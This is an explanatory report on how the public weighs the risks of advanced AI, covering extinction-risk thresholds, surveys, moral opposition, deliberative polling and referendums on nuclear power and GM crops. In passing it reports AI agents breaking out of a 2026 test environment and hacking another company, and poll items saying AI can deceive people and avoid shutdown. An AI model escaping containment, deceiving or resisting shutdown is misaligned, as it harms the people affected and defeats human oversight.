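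Jones also considers a society that can stop using AI whenever it likes. AI makes people 10% richer each year but brings a 1% risk of extinction each year. Using AI for another year is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when the 1% risk offsets the 10% gain. With the slow formula, this happens when 6 + ln *c* = 10, which means people are 55 times as rich. Getting there takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With the fast formula, they should stop after four or five years, when they are about 1.6 times as rich and have taken a total extinction risk of about 4%.

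The acceptable risk rises if AI also cures diseases, because extra healthy years don't lose value the way extra money does. If AI doubled how long people lived and made nobody richer, *V*₁ would be twice *V*₀ and the limit would be 50% on either formula. Jones finds that even people who get little from extra wealth should accept much larger risks when AI also lowers mortality. This may partly explain why Americans who don't want AI stopped often mention the hope of medical breakthroughs. A patient with a year to live has a much smaller *V*₀ than her healthy neighbour, so she could sensibly accept a risk that her neighbour refuses.

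The calculation covers only people alive today, and including later generations can lower the limit dramatically. Suppose humanity will last 10,000 years unless AI destroys it, and AI would double the value of every year, but people would make the same discoveries without it 50 years later. Then *V*₁ is 20,000 and *V*₀ is 19,950, and the limit is only 0.25%. The calculation also leaves out whether anyone may impose the risk on people who refuse it. And it assumes that extinction is worth zero, though some people see the end of the world as part of a divine plan. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* reports a study in which nearly one in three participants expected the world to end in their lifetime. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to see this as a necessary step toward something better, but they were thinking of an end brought about by God, and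 a disaster caused by a company may not resemble that.

Another option is to wait. Suppose that building AI now carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that a delay would reduce *V*₁ by 2% but cut the risk to 5%. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93 of *V*₁, compared with 0.90 for going ahead. So a person who would accept a 50% risk if she had no other choice should still want to wait. She could reasonably tell a pollster that AI should slow down but not stop, without neglecting probabilities or objecting to AI on principle.

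### What people say the risk is

To compare people's attitudes with this limit, researchers would need to know how likely people think extinction is. In June 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and weighted the answers to match the population. The average was 26%, but the median was 15%, because a minority gave very high answers. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would say exactly zero.

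A person should accept AI at risk *p* only if it makes the future better by at least 1/(1 − *p*) − 1. This threshold is about 1% at the most common estimate of the risk, 18% at the median estimate and 35% at the average. People who value wealth and long life in the same way could therefore disagree about AI just because their estimates of the risk differ so much.

It is doubtful, though, that people believe the numbers they gave. In the same survey, 68% worried at most "only a little bit" about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives. A patient told that she had a 15% chance of dying from a disease would probably worry more than that. The difference may be reasonable, since extinction by 2100 could come after a respondent's death, and the question about worry covered only daily life. But some people probably also chose a number in the middle because they had no idea. Rethink Priorities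 warns that people may not understand what different probabilities imply, and that the answers could depend heavily on how the question is put. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey that offered verbal answers, about two-thirds chose "not at all likely".

The survey also asked whether people agreed with a Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An estimated 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction from AI is 1% can agree without contradicting themselves, because a 1% chance of everyone dying is a large risk.

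None of this shows how much risk people would tolerate. Someone who puts the risk at 15% may find that outrageous, or acceptable in exchange for a cure for cancer. To find out, pollsters would have to ask people whether they would accept or refuse AI with a stated risk and a stated benefit, which they didn't do in the surveys described here.

### The danger of not building it

People who want limits on AI may also fear their country falling behind. In September 2023, YouGov polled 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute. Vox reported that the poll tested five versions of the argument that America should get advanced AI before China, and that most people rejected each one. For example, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful AI models could become even if American companies might fall behind China, while 14% disagreed.

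The institute campaigns for regulation, but agreement bias of about 10 points cannot explain a 53-point gap. It is less clear what people thought they were giving up. American companies falling behind sounds like a loss for their shareholders, and a question about China getting a decisive military advantage might have had a very different result. In the 2026 CBS News poll, people gave keeping up with China as one reason for not wanting AI stopped completely. The two polls are compatible, since a country can restrict its most powerful models and still compete.

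Whether competition should make people accept more risk depends on what the rival does. Suppose that a rival's AI would cause extinction with probability *q*, and would otherwise leave people here no better off than without AI. If building AI here stops the rival from building it, the highest acceptable risk is

1 − (1 − *q*)*V*₀/*V*₁

With a gain of 10% and a *q* of 10%, the limit is 1 − 0.9/1.1, or 18%, twice the limit without a rival. But if the rival goes ahead regardless, everyone faces its 10% risk in either case. The factor (1 − *q*) then appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, leaving the limit at 9%. A frightening rival is therefore a good reason to take more risk only if doing so would stop the rival or make its AI safer. Neither poll included a question about whether people expected that.

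The danger of going without a technology is easier to imagine with military AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had Ipsos survey 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan, in January 2026. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated the benefits of AI in general and four of its risks: unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters, and threats to humanity's existence.

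People who saw more risk in AI supported military AI slightly more, although the researchers had predicted they would support it less. Among people with similar views on AI's benefits, military force and the other matters in the model, each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support. The equivalent figure for perceived benefit was 0.45 points. People who saw more risk were also more supportive of the defence system that kills without human intervention, although people in every country studied found this the least appropriate use.

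Jungherr and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who think AI is dangerous may also think that other countries will use it, so their own army needs it too. Or people who rate AI as very risky may just mean that it is powerful and important. Results from Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland give some support to the first explanation, because people there who distrusted Russia more were slightly more supportive of military AI. But the first explanation also implies that people with more confidence in international rules should see less need for military AI, and they supported it more.

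Another possible explanation for both unexpected associations is that some people give high ratings to almost everything. They would report more risk, more confidence in international rules and more support for military AI, even if these opinions were unrelated. The two associations are the same size, at 0.10, which is consistent with this explanation. It would also help explain why people who said that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were no less supportive of military AI overall. However, they did object to the defence system that kills without human intervention, as expected if they meant what they said.

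The study shows that seeing AI as risky doesn't automatically make people reject it. Someone may think AI could destroy humanity and still want their country's army to have it, just as many people who fear nuclear war want their country to keep its nuclear weapons.

### What researchers haven't tested

None of the studies in this section varied the size of a possible AI catastrophe while keeping expected deaths the same. In ORI's *The End of the World*, a description of a planned project on public views of extinction and other global catastrophes, the existing research is called "scanty". An experiment on AI could give each participant one of these descriptions, along with the same benefit:

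| Deaths if the AI fails | Chance of failure | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 80 million | 100 |

If people are averse to catastrophe, fewer of them should accept the AI in the lower rows. The same would happen if they ignored the chance of failure. To tell these explanations apart, some participants should see a different chance of failure with the same number of deaths. If numbing is stronger than both effects, more people should accept the AI in the lower rows, because 1 million deaths would not feel 1,000 times as bad as 1,000 deaths.

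A second experiment could ask participants whether they would accept an AI that cures most diseases but has a chance of causing human extinction, which would be 0.1%, 1% or 10% depending on the group. Acceptance should fall sharply as the chance rises if people weigh benefits against risks, but about as many should refuse at 0.1% as at 10% if they neglect probability. Refusals could also be similar across the groups because people think nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's lives at any odds. To distinguish between these two explanations, the researchers could tell half of each group that every country had approved the project in a referendum. This should reassure people who object to the lack of consent, but not people who are too frightened to think about the odds.

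## Whether opposition changes with evidence and discussion

Someone who thinks that nobody may gamble with other people's lives will refuse advanced AI at any odds. Psychologists call an objection consequence-insensitive if the person who holds it says it stands whatever the harms and benefits. Many people object to organ sales in this way and would ban them even if a market left people better off on average.

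Companies couldn't win over some opponents of AI even by curing diseases or passing safety tests. Others will probably accept AI if it proves safe and useful. Researchers disagree about how many opponents belong to each group, mainly because they disagree about whether people who say nothing would change their minds mean it.

### A measure from research on food

The usual way to measure consequence insensitivity comes from research on genetically modified (GM) food. In the summer of 2013, Scott et al. (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, asked a sample of Americans whether they agreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals:

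| Statement, in short | What agreement indicates |
|---|---|
| I do not oppose this | Support |
| It should be prohibited however great the benefits and small the risks | Consequence insensitivity |
| Allowing some of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much | Quantity insensitivity |
| It would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought it was fine | Universalism |

The researchers counted people as absolute opponents if they disagreed with the first statement and agreed with the second. Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 515 (64%) opposed genetic modification, and 366 of those (71%) were absolute opponents. The researchers excluded the 56 people who agreed with both statements. This also removed anyone who agrees with every statement in a survey, so agreement bias is probably a smaller problem here than in many polls.

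Absolute opponents also felt more disgust when they imagined someone eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk. They rated it 5.5 out of 9 on average, compared with 4.4 for other opponents and 2.6 for supporters. Once the researchers took disgust into account, anger didn't distinguish absolute opponents from other opponents. A critic of Kass's argument about repugnance might conclude that absolute opponents have simply turned their revulsion into a rule.

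But Scott and colleagues also asked the same people about fishing that kills dolphins, and 72% were absolutely opposed to it. Anger, rather than disgust, distinguished these absolute opponents. So people can give absolute answers for different reasons, and few would call it irrational to refuse to weigh dolphin deaths against cheaper tuna.

Absolute answers are common in Europe too. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, surveyed 1,599 people and found that 81% of opponents in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France were consequence-insensitive. These people were also more willing than other opponents to take part in activism, so politicians may hear from them more often than their numbers suggest.

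### Moral opposition to AI

The psychologists Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht, Yoel Inbar and colleagues applied this approach to AI in the working paper *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. Inbar also worked on the research on GM food.

They first looked for moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI contained about as much moral language as those about GM food and vaccines, and the amount surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. This is evidence that journalists wrote about AI in moral terms, but not necessarily that they or their readers objected to AI. A journalist who likes AI could still use moral language in a headline about criminals using it to cheat pensioners.

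The researchers then asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Opposition ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the use. Most opponents said they would object whatever the risks and benefits, that the amount of AI made no difference, and that it would be wrong everywhere. Opponents who would not be swayed by consequences therefore made up between 22% and 44% of the sample for the least popular use, and at most 6% for the most popular. The comparable figure for GM food in 2013 was 46%.

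An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* covered AI art, AI companions, legal AI and chatbots. Most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for the first three but not for chatbots. More people have probably tried a chatbot than an AI lawyer, so opponents of chatbots may have had more specific complaints that a better product could fix.

People who objected to one use of AI tended to object to others, and a single general score captured their answers better than separate scores for each use. Someone who believes that AI is unreliable, or that the companies behind it are greedy, will also give similar answers about art and law. She could have reached either belief by reading about AI, and could give it up the same way. The pattern therefore doesn't show that moral attitudes come first and people find their reasons later, although the earlier version of the paper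 took it as support for that idea.

The opponents with the strongest moral attitudes typically justified them in practical terms. Suppose a translator objects to AI because it makes mistakes. Her friend shows her that it now makes very few, and she replies that it is taking people's jobs. She may be making excuses for a gut feeling, but she may also have had two reasons all along, and her friend has answered only one. Excuses would be more likely if she kept thinking of new reasons and cared about none of them for long.

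### Whether people mean "no matter what"

*No Absolutism Here* (2016), published in the same journal issue as the first GM food study, criticised it for finding only "empty absolutism", because people had predicted how they would react in a hypothetical situation and nobody had checked. It also claimed that the harm absolute opponents saw in GM food accounted for 30 times as much of the variation in their moral judgements as disgust did. Scott and colleagues dispute the figure. Even if it is right, a correlation between perceived harm and disapproval can't show what people would think if the harm disappeared. Many people, for example, think that torture is harmful and that it would be wrong even without the harm.

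*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* gives stronger evidence against the claim that many opponents are absolutists. It describes five studies of how people understood the statement about prohibition. Most of the supposed absolutists misunderstood the statement, couldn't give a valid answer, or both. When the researchers explained the question more clearly and screened out people who couldn't validly answer it, absolutism fell to almost zero. Most opponents were also willing to welcome GM food in a world where it was safe and useful, once the researchers had helped them imagine one.

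People could misread the statement because it requires them to set aside what they believe about the risks, which is hard for someone who is sure that the risks are large. Such a person may treat a question about a ban "however small the risks" as a question about whether GM food should be banned, and say yes. But the screening might also remove some true absolutists. A person who insists that GM food could never be safe may have misunderstood the question, or may reject its premise because of a moral conviction about nature.

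Another limitation of the imagined world is that opponents who would welcome GM food if it were safe still have to be convinced that it is. In a 2015 Pew survey that Scott and colleagues cite, 88% of scientists thought GM food was safe to eat, but only 37% of the public did, although GM crops had been in general use for about 20 years. An opponent can care a great deal about consequences and still ignore the evidence because she doesn't trust the people who produced it, which makes her hard to tell apart from someone with an absolute objection.

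Inbar later found that people don't take their own absolute answers literally. Inbar and Waldhof (2022), in *Mitigating consequence insensitivity for genetically engineered crops*, surveyed 3,025 Germans. A large majority of those who opposed the crops said that risks and benefits were irrelevant to their view, but their answers to further questions often didn't fit an unconditional ban. Inbar and Waldhof conclude that people who claim to be consequence-insensitive are expressing a strong moral belief, not describing the policy they want. The same is probably true of people who give absolute answers about AI, so those answers may not rule out a later change of mind.

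Inbar and Waldhof also found that a substantial minority of supporters were consequence-insensitive, meaning they would allow a technology however much harm it did. Researchers who only ask whether opponents would change their minds will miss these people. Some AI enthusiasts may well think this way, for instance because they believe governments have no right to forbid research.

Some absolute opponents of genetically engineered (GE) food do change their minds. In conference slides titled *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019), between 9% and 31% of them did so after a message, depending on which message they got. The researchers concluded that absolute opponents responded specifically to moral counterarguments. If so, a company that answers a moral objection with safety data is not addressing it. However, everybody in the group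 started out as an absolute opponent, so anyone who had misread the question or clicked the wrong box the first time could only move away from absolute opposition when asked again. At least some of the 9% may therefore have been correcting an error rather than changing their minds.

### Refusing to use AI

What people do is better evidence of a conviction than what they tell a pollster. For *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, researchers contacted earlier participants again, 75 or 573 days after the survey, and gave them a grading task. They could use AI for it, and those with stronger moral objections to AI used it less even when it would have benefited them. Each additional standard deviation of moralization went with 42% less use. If this holds along the whole scale, and a person with average views uses AI ten times, someone one standard deviation above average would use it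 about six times, and someone two standard deviations above would use it

10 × 0.58² = 3.4 times

So people's survey answers matched their behavior, and their attitudes lasted more than a year and a half. But their objections may not have caused them to avoid AI. People who expect AI to grade badly, or who have never learned to use it, might both disapprove of it more and use it less. Some participants may also have objected morally to this particular task, believing, for example, that a student deserves to have a human read her essay.

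The task also didn't test whether evidence changes minds. Participants learned that AI would be useful to them, which doesn't address the objection that it harms other people. A vegetarian who turns down a free steak shows that she is sincere, but she might still start eating meat if scientists convinced her that cows can't suffer.

### From companions to superintelligence

These studies covered things like AI art and AI companions, and people probably oppose superintelligence for different reasons. Someone who wants AI-generated paintings banned may believe that a painting should express what a human being felt. But someone who opposes superintelligence because it might cause human extinction is objecting to a consequence, and would no longer have that objection if somebody proved to them that the danger didn't exist.

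The polls also suggest that much of the opposition to advanced AI is conditional. Many respondents to the Quinnipiac and Future of Life Institute polls supported halts that would last only until someone had evaluated or proven the systems' safety. Some of them may think such proof is impossible, and it is hard to see how a company could prove that a superintelligent system is safe before building one. For these respondents, "until it is proven safe" may mean "never", even though they care only about consequences.

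Others would object even to a safe superintelligence. One person might think that human beings should govern themselves, and that handing the most important decisions to a machine would be wrong even if it made them well. Another might object that a few companies are deciding for everyone. Evidence about risks and benefits wouldn't change her mind, but a referendum might. Her answer to the question about prohibition would still get her classified as consequence-insensitive.

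Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that a principled objection to AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what people know about AI. This is the right question, because refusing to weigh costs and benefits isn't a mistake in itself. Most people would refuse to let a hospital kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs, and they wouldn't need a study of the effects to decide. It is harder to say what makes AI, or some use of it, similar to killing a patient. If an opponent can name the wrong, such as deceiving a lonely person into believing that a machine loves her, others can discuss it. Someone who objects equally to every use of AI has a harder task, because they would have to identify a wrong common to uses as different as writing a love letter and forecasting the weather.

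### What kind of evidence could matter

In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people about AI in five jobs, from lawyer to telemarketer, or in five personal uses related to health. Participants said whether each system should be developed and why, then completed a sentence about what would change their minds. The researchers distinguished cost-benefit reasons, such as saving time, from rule-based reasons, such as the view that it would be inherently wrong not to have a human do the work. People gave rule-based reasons more often when they thought a system shouldn't be developed. One such reason was that some work needs a human, for example because it calls for empathy.

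This agrees with the finding that many opponents have moral objections. However, moral rules mostly forbid things, so people will mention them more often when they oppose something. Few people would support a recipe assistant on the grounds that no rule forbids it, for example. Some reasons are also difficult to classify. "Children need a human teacher" could be a principle, or it could be a prediction that children will learn less from a machine, which a school could test. An AI model classified the answers, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with people's on whether a reason was cost-benefit or rule-based, but both may have been unable to tell what a participant meant by seven words.

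The question about switching is a useful addition because it allows for conditions other than safety and benefits. Mun and colleagues sorted the conditions by whether they concerned the system's performance, how people use it or its effects on society. For instance, an opponent of AI teachers might accept them as long as a human teacher stays in the classroom. A promise from the school to keep one might change her mind, but test results showing that the AI teaches fractions well would not.

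Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, tried to predict which uses people will resist. They drew up a list of 100, from thanking an AI assistant to letting AI determine criminal sentences. Each of 589 Americans saw 12 of them, ticked which of five qualities applied to each, and then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. The researchers' model has roughly this form, with a positive weight *w* for each quality:

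acceptability = constant − *w*₁ × risk + *w*₂ × benefit − *w*₃ × dishonesty − *w*₄ × unnaturalness − *w*₅ × reduced accountability

Here each quality is measured as the share of people who ticked it. The researchers tested the model by fitting it to 99 uses, predicting the average acceptability of the hundredth, and repeating this for every use on the list. They had predicted that the model would explain at least half of the differences in average acceptability, and they report that it was very accurate.

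On this model, evidence that AI is safe and useful affects only the first two qualities. People may still reject an AI girlfriend because they find the relationship dishonest and unnatural, even if they agree that it cheers up its user. But new facts and laws can affect the other qualities too. If people object that AI makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a decision, a law that makes companies liable could address that, and labeling a chatbot as AI could make it less deceptive. Unnaturalness is the hardest to change, although people may stop noticing it as they get used to a technology.

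The model is more useful for comparing uses than for predicting whether a particular person will change their mind. Only 37% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the uses, so knowing each use's average rating would help little in predicting how any one person rated it. Participants also ticked the qualities shortly before they judged acceptability, and a person who dislikes AI judges may tick "risky", "dishonest" and "unnatural" just to express that dislike.

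People with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable, and Eriksson and colleagues report that the five qualities help explain why. People may see more benefit in AI once they have used it. But those who already approve of AI are also more likely to try it, so we can't assume that using it would make opponents more accepting.

### What happens when people discuss AI

A survey catches most people before they have thought much about AI. Deliberative polls are meant to find out what they would think if they had time and good information. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method, which usually works like this:

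1. Researchers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to a discussion, in person or online.
2. Participants get briefing materials that people on different sides of the issue have checked for balance.
3. They discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator and agree on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with each other.
4. They answer the original survey again, privately.

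The better studies also survey a control group that doesn't take part. Suppose support for pausing AI falls from 60% to 50% among participants, but also falls from 60% to 57% in the control group because of something in the news. The estimated effect of the event is then

(50 − 60) − (57 − 60) = −7 percentage points

Like a deliberative poll, a citizens' assembly selects its members by lottery, but it is usually smaller and lasts longer. Members meet over several weekends and hear from experts and campaigners. They then write recommendations, defend them to each other and vote on them, whereas a deliberative poll measures how individual opinions change.

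In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held online discussions with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about how AI chatbots should behave. That autumn, a People's Panel of 11 members of the British public followed events around the government's AI Safety Summit. Its recommendations included a global body to govern AI. In early 2024, 60 randomly selected people in Belgium met over several weekends to work out what they wanted from European AI policy.

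These groups are not equally useful as evidence of public opinion. A vote among 60 members has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, even if the lottery that chose them was perfectly random, and a vote among 11 people is almost no evidence of how the country would vote. It makes more sense to judge a small panel by its arguments. Meta's forum was large enough to measure changes in opinion, but Meta makes chatbots and chose to ask how they should behave, so a participant who thought companies should stop building more powerful AI would have had little opportunity to say so.

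The method raises a further problem with moral opponents, who may not come. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, is concerned that they avoid such discussions. Suppose that 20% of the public is absolutely opposed to AI, and that these people are half as likely as everyone else to accept an invitation. Their share of the participants would be

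(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 11%

If people who don't accept AI stay away from a discussion event, the event may seem to show that informed people accept it. Organisers usually balance the sample by age, sex and education, which wouldn't correct this. They would also have to balance it by attitudes to AI.

Balanced information is also harder to provide about advanced AI than about most subjects. On GM food, organisers can report what the major scientific bodies agree on. Experts on AI disagree about whether extinction is a serious possibility, so participants' conclusions may depend on which experts the organisers invite and how much time each one gets. If participants come away more worried, they may have learned something about AI, or the most worried expert may have been the best speaker. Comparing two groups that heard different experts would help show which.

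Discussion could nevertheless reveal more about absolute opponents than another survey. A moderator can ask a woman who would ban AI companions "no matter what" whether she would deny one to a dying man with no family. She may make an exception, explain that her survey answer didn't reflect her view, or stand by her answer and say why. The critics of the GM food research think most people would give one of the first two responses. Researchers could test this by including the statement about prohibition in the surveys before and after the event.

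### Opinion before and after the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, which is close to what people worried about advanced AI had warned of. The incident was a rough test of how opinion responds to bad news. If opposition follows evidence, it should have grown afterward.

Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September, and the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives hardly changed.

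A small shift could easily have escaped notice. If each poll has a margin of error of 3 points, the margin for the difference between them is

√(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points

If half of Americans had heard about the attack, and one in 15 of those came to expect more harm from AI because of it, the total would rise by 3.3 points, which the two polls couldn't reliably detect. It would be surprising if the attack had changed opinion much nationally, since many people missed the story, and headlines about existential risk only slightly changed the beliefs of people who had just read them in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

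Something else may also have pushed opinion the other way over the same months, such as more people starting to use AI and finding it helpful. If this lowered the share who expected harm by 3 points and the attack raised it by 3, the polls would show no change. A rise wouldn't have proved that the attack was responsible either, since people could have been reacting to layoffs, new data centres or the election campaign.

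The total can also hide changes of mind. Quinnipiac interviewed different people each time, so one group may have become more worried while another became less worried. The question was about daily life, so it would not have captured the views of someone who wanted much stricter laws after the attack but still expected AI to help with her tax return.

Many Americans were worried about AI before the attack, which may only have confirmed what they thought. It would also have made little difference to people who would oppose or allow AI whatever its consequences. Any change in opinion would have to come mostly from people in between.

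Opinion did change over a longer period. The AIMS survey found that Americans' opposition to building sentient or smarter-than-human AI grew between late 2021 and spring 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two waves, though the survey can't show that it caused the increase. If it did, people may have been responding more to seeing for the first time what AI could do than to an accident.

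## What weight public attitudes have and should have in decisions on AI

Opposition to advanced AI affects what companies build only if voters or politicians act on it. Three European countries have let voters decide about nuclear power or GM crops, and enough time has passed to see what followed.

### Three votes on feared technologies

| Vote | What people voted on | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
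| Austria, November 1978 | Opening the country's first nuclear power plant | 50.5% against | The plant never opened, and the constitution now forbids nuclear power plants |
| Sweden, March 1980 | How quickly to close all reactors | 38.7% for closing them by 1990, 58.0% for closing them later | Six reactors still run |
| Switzerland, November 2005 | A five-year ban on growing GM crops commercially | 55.7% in favour | Parliament has repeatedly extended the ban |

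Engineers had already finished the Austrian plant, at Zwentendorf, when people voted on it. According to Surf Wiki's *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum*, the ballot asked whether a parliamentary resolution of 7 July 1978 on the peaceful use of nuclear energy should become law. No won by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709, so the plant would have opened if 15,035 opponents had voted yes.

Besides fear of radiation, Austrians had a political reason to vote no. *The nuclear power referendum in Austria* (Pelinka, 1983) describes how the campaign indirectly became a contest between government and opposition. The conservative People's Party had withdrawn its support for the plant the year before, according to Haus der Geschichte Österreich's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky also linked a yes vote to his political future, according to the plant's website, NPP Zwentendorf.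 An Austrian who thought the plant was safe could therefore vote no in the hope of getting rid of Kreisky. If only 1 in 100 no voters did this and would otherwise have voted yes, they decided the result. Others may have voted yes out of loyalty to Kreisky although the plant worried them, and the totals don't show which group was larger.

Austrians were not always hostile to nuclear power. In the early 1970s, more than half of people around Zwentendorf supported the plant and over 30% were indifferent, according to Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*. The government began an information campaign in 1976, but almost everyone who came to its events was an opponent, and opponents used the events to recruit supporters and get into the news. Parliament banned nuclear power soon after the referendum, but politicians kept arguing about it until the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Bayer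 concludes that political parties and interest groups did more than the protest movement or the public to create today's firm opposition. If he is right, Austrian attitudes are partly a result of the country's nuclear policy, not only a cause of it.

All three options in Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power promised to end it eventually. Kireev's *Sweden. Nuclear Power Referendum 1980* gives 18.9% for closing the reactors at the end of their lifetimes, 39.1% for doing so with extra conditions, and 38.7% for closing them by 1990. The anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen says the Social Democrats added a second option for a slow phase-out to split the vote, because the public favoured a quick stop. But a second slow option would normally split the slow vote, so it could only have hurt the quick stop by attracting people who would otherwise have chosen it, perhaps because they wanted a slow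 option that the Conservatives didn't support. Swedes who wanted to keep nuclear power for good had no option for that, so the result doesn't show how many people wanted to end it.

The vote took place a year after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but TIME's *A key vote on energy policy heartens pronuke forces in Europe* reported that the accident mattered less to voters than warnings of unemployment, recession and higher energy costs. In the six districts that already had reactors, supporters of nuclear power won by as much as 3 to 1. These supporters may have trusted a plant they knew, or weighed its risks against its benefits. But many of them probably worked at the plant or had a relative who did, and anyone terrified of reactors had a reason to live elsewhere.

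*Preference, Expectations, and Voting in Sweden's Referendum on Nuclear Power* (Granberg and Holmberg, 1986) found that Swedes mostly voted for what they wanted, with no solid evidence that they joined the side they expected to win. That finding doesn't show whether their preferences came from fear, self-interest or party loyalty. *Energy Opinion Compared Across Time and Space* (Holmberg and Hedberg, 2013) notes that opponents of nuclear power also tended to see many of the problems of nuclear waste differently from supporters. A general feeling about nuclear power could have shaped their view of the waste, or worry about the waste could have turned them against nuclear power.

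The referendum was advisory, and Sweden later aimed to close its last reactor by 2010. In 2009 the government agreed to let companies replace old reactors with new ones.

Swiss voters didn't treat all gene technology alike. In 1998 about two-thirds of them rejected an initiative that would have banned research on genetically modified animals and patents on modified organisms. Seven years later, most voted for a temporary ban on growing GM crops. Someone disgusted by gene technology would have supported both initiatives, while someone weighing benefits and risks might have supported only the second, since medical research could lead to cures but GM crops offered shoppers little. The results fit Siegrist's finding that expected benefits were important to whether the Swiss accepted gene technology. However, the second ban was also easier for a cautious person to support because it was temporary.

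The five-year ban is still in force more than 20 years later, and the Swedish reactors that were supposed to close are still running. People who vote for a temporary pause on AI, or for a gradual end to it, can't be sure of getting what they voted for.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on an open letter about superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute. The letter calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the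 AI researcher Stuart Russell, who also signed, says the proposal isn't a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

The institute published a poll with the letter. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents read that superhuman AI would greatly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, that supporters expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, from a publication whose publisher receives money from the institute, reports how the cautious answers divided:

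| View of superhuman AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 16% |

The first two rows add up to the institute's headline figure of 64%, but the people in them want different things. If superhuman AI were confirmed safe and everyone stuck to their answer, the 30% would still refuse it, while up to 66% (34 + 16 + 16) might accept it. The same poll could therefore yield a majority against building superintelligence now and a majority for building it later.

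Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible" from 100%. The 95% includes about 11% who were content with normal business processes, as well as everyone who was ambiguous or unsure. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the 5% as supporters of the "status quo", but someone who wanted to keep things as they are could have chosen normal business processes, thinking that companies already operate that way.

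The poll also found that 72% of people who scored high on a test about what AI can do gave one of the two cautious answers, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the test's correct answers included the claims that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. People who believe these claims have an obvious reason to be cautious, so the test partly measured how dangerous respondents thought AI was.

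Support for particular policies needs similarly careful interpretation. Among respondents who worked on AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and at least as many supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both.

### State laws and a voluntary accord

New York and California have gone further than Congress by requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. These laws respond to some of the public's concerns, but they don't require the slowdown that some people told pollsters they wanted.

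The Trump administration and much of the industry want a single federal framework for AI. In Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, the pro-industry group Leading the Future presents a national framework as the alternative to a patchwork of state laws. Companies save money if they have to follow one law instead of 50, which is a reason to pass a federal law. But cancelling the state laws before Congress has agreed on one would remove the duties they place on companies without replacing them.

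At the end of September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Such an accord may be enough while the companies want to reassure people, but a company that fell behind a competitor could drop its promises when they mattered most.

Trump's AI policy didn't follow public opinion closely. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that 67% of adults disapproved of how he handled AI. He opposed slowing AI down because he feared China would gain an advantage, but slightly less than half of the public thought it highly important for the government to compete with China.

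### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

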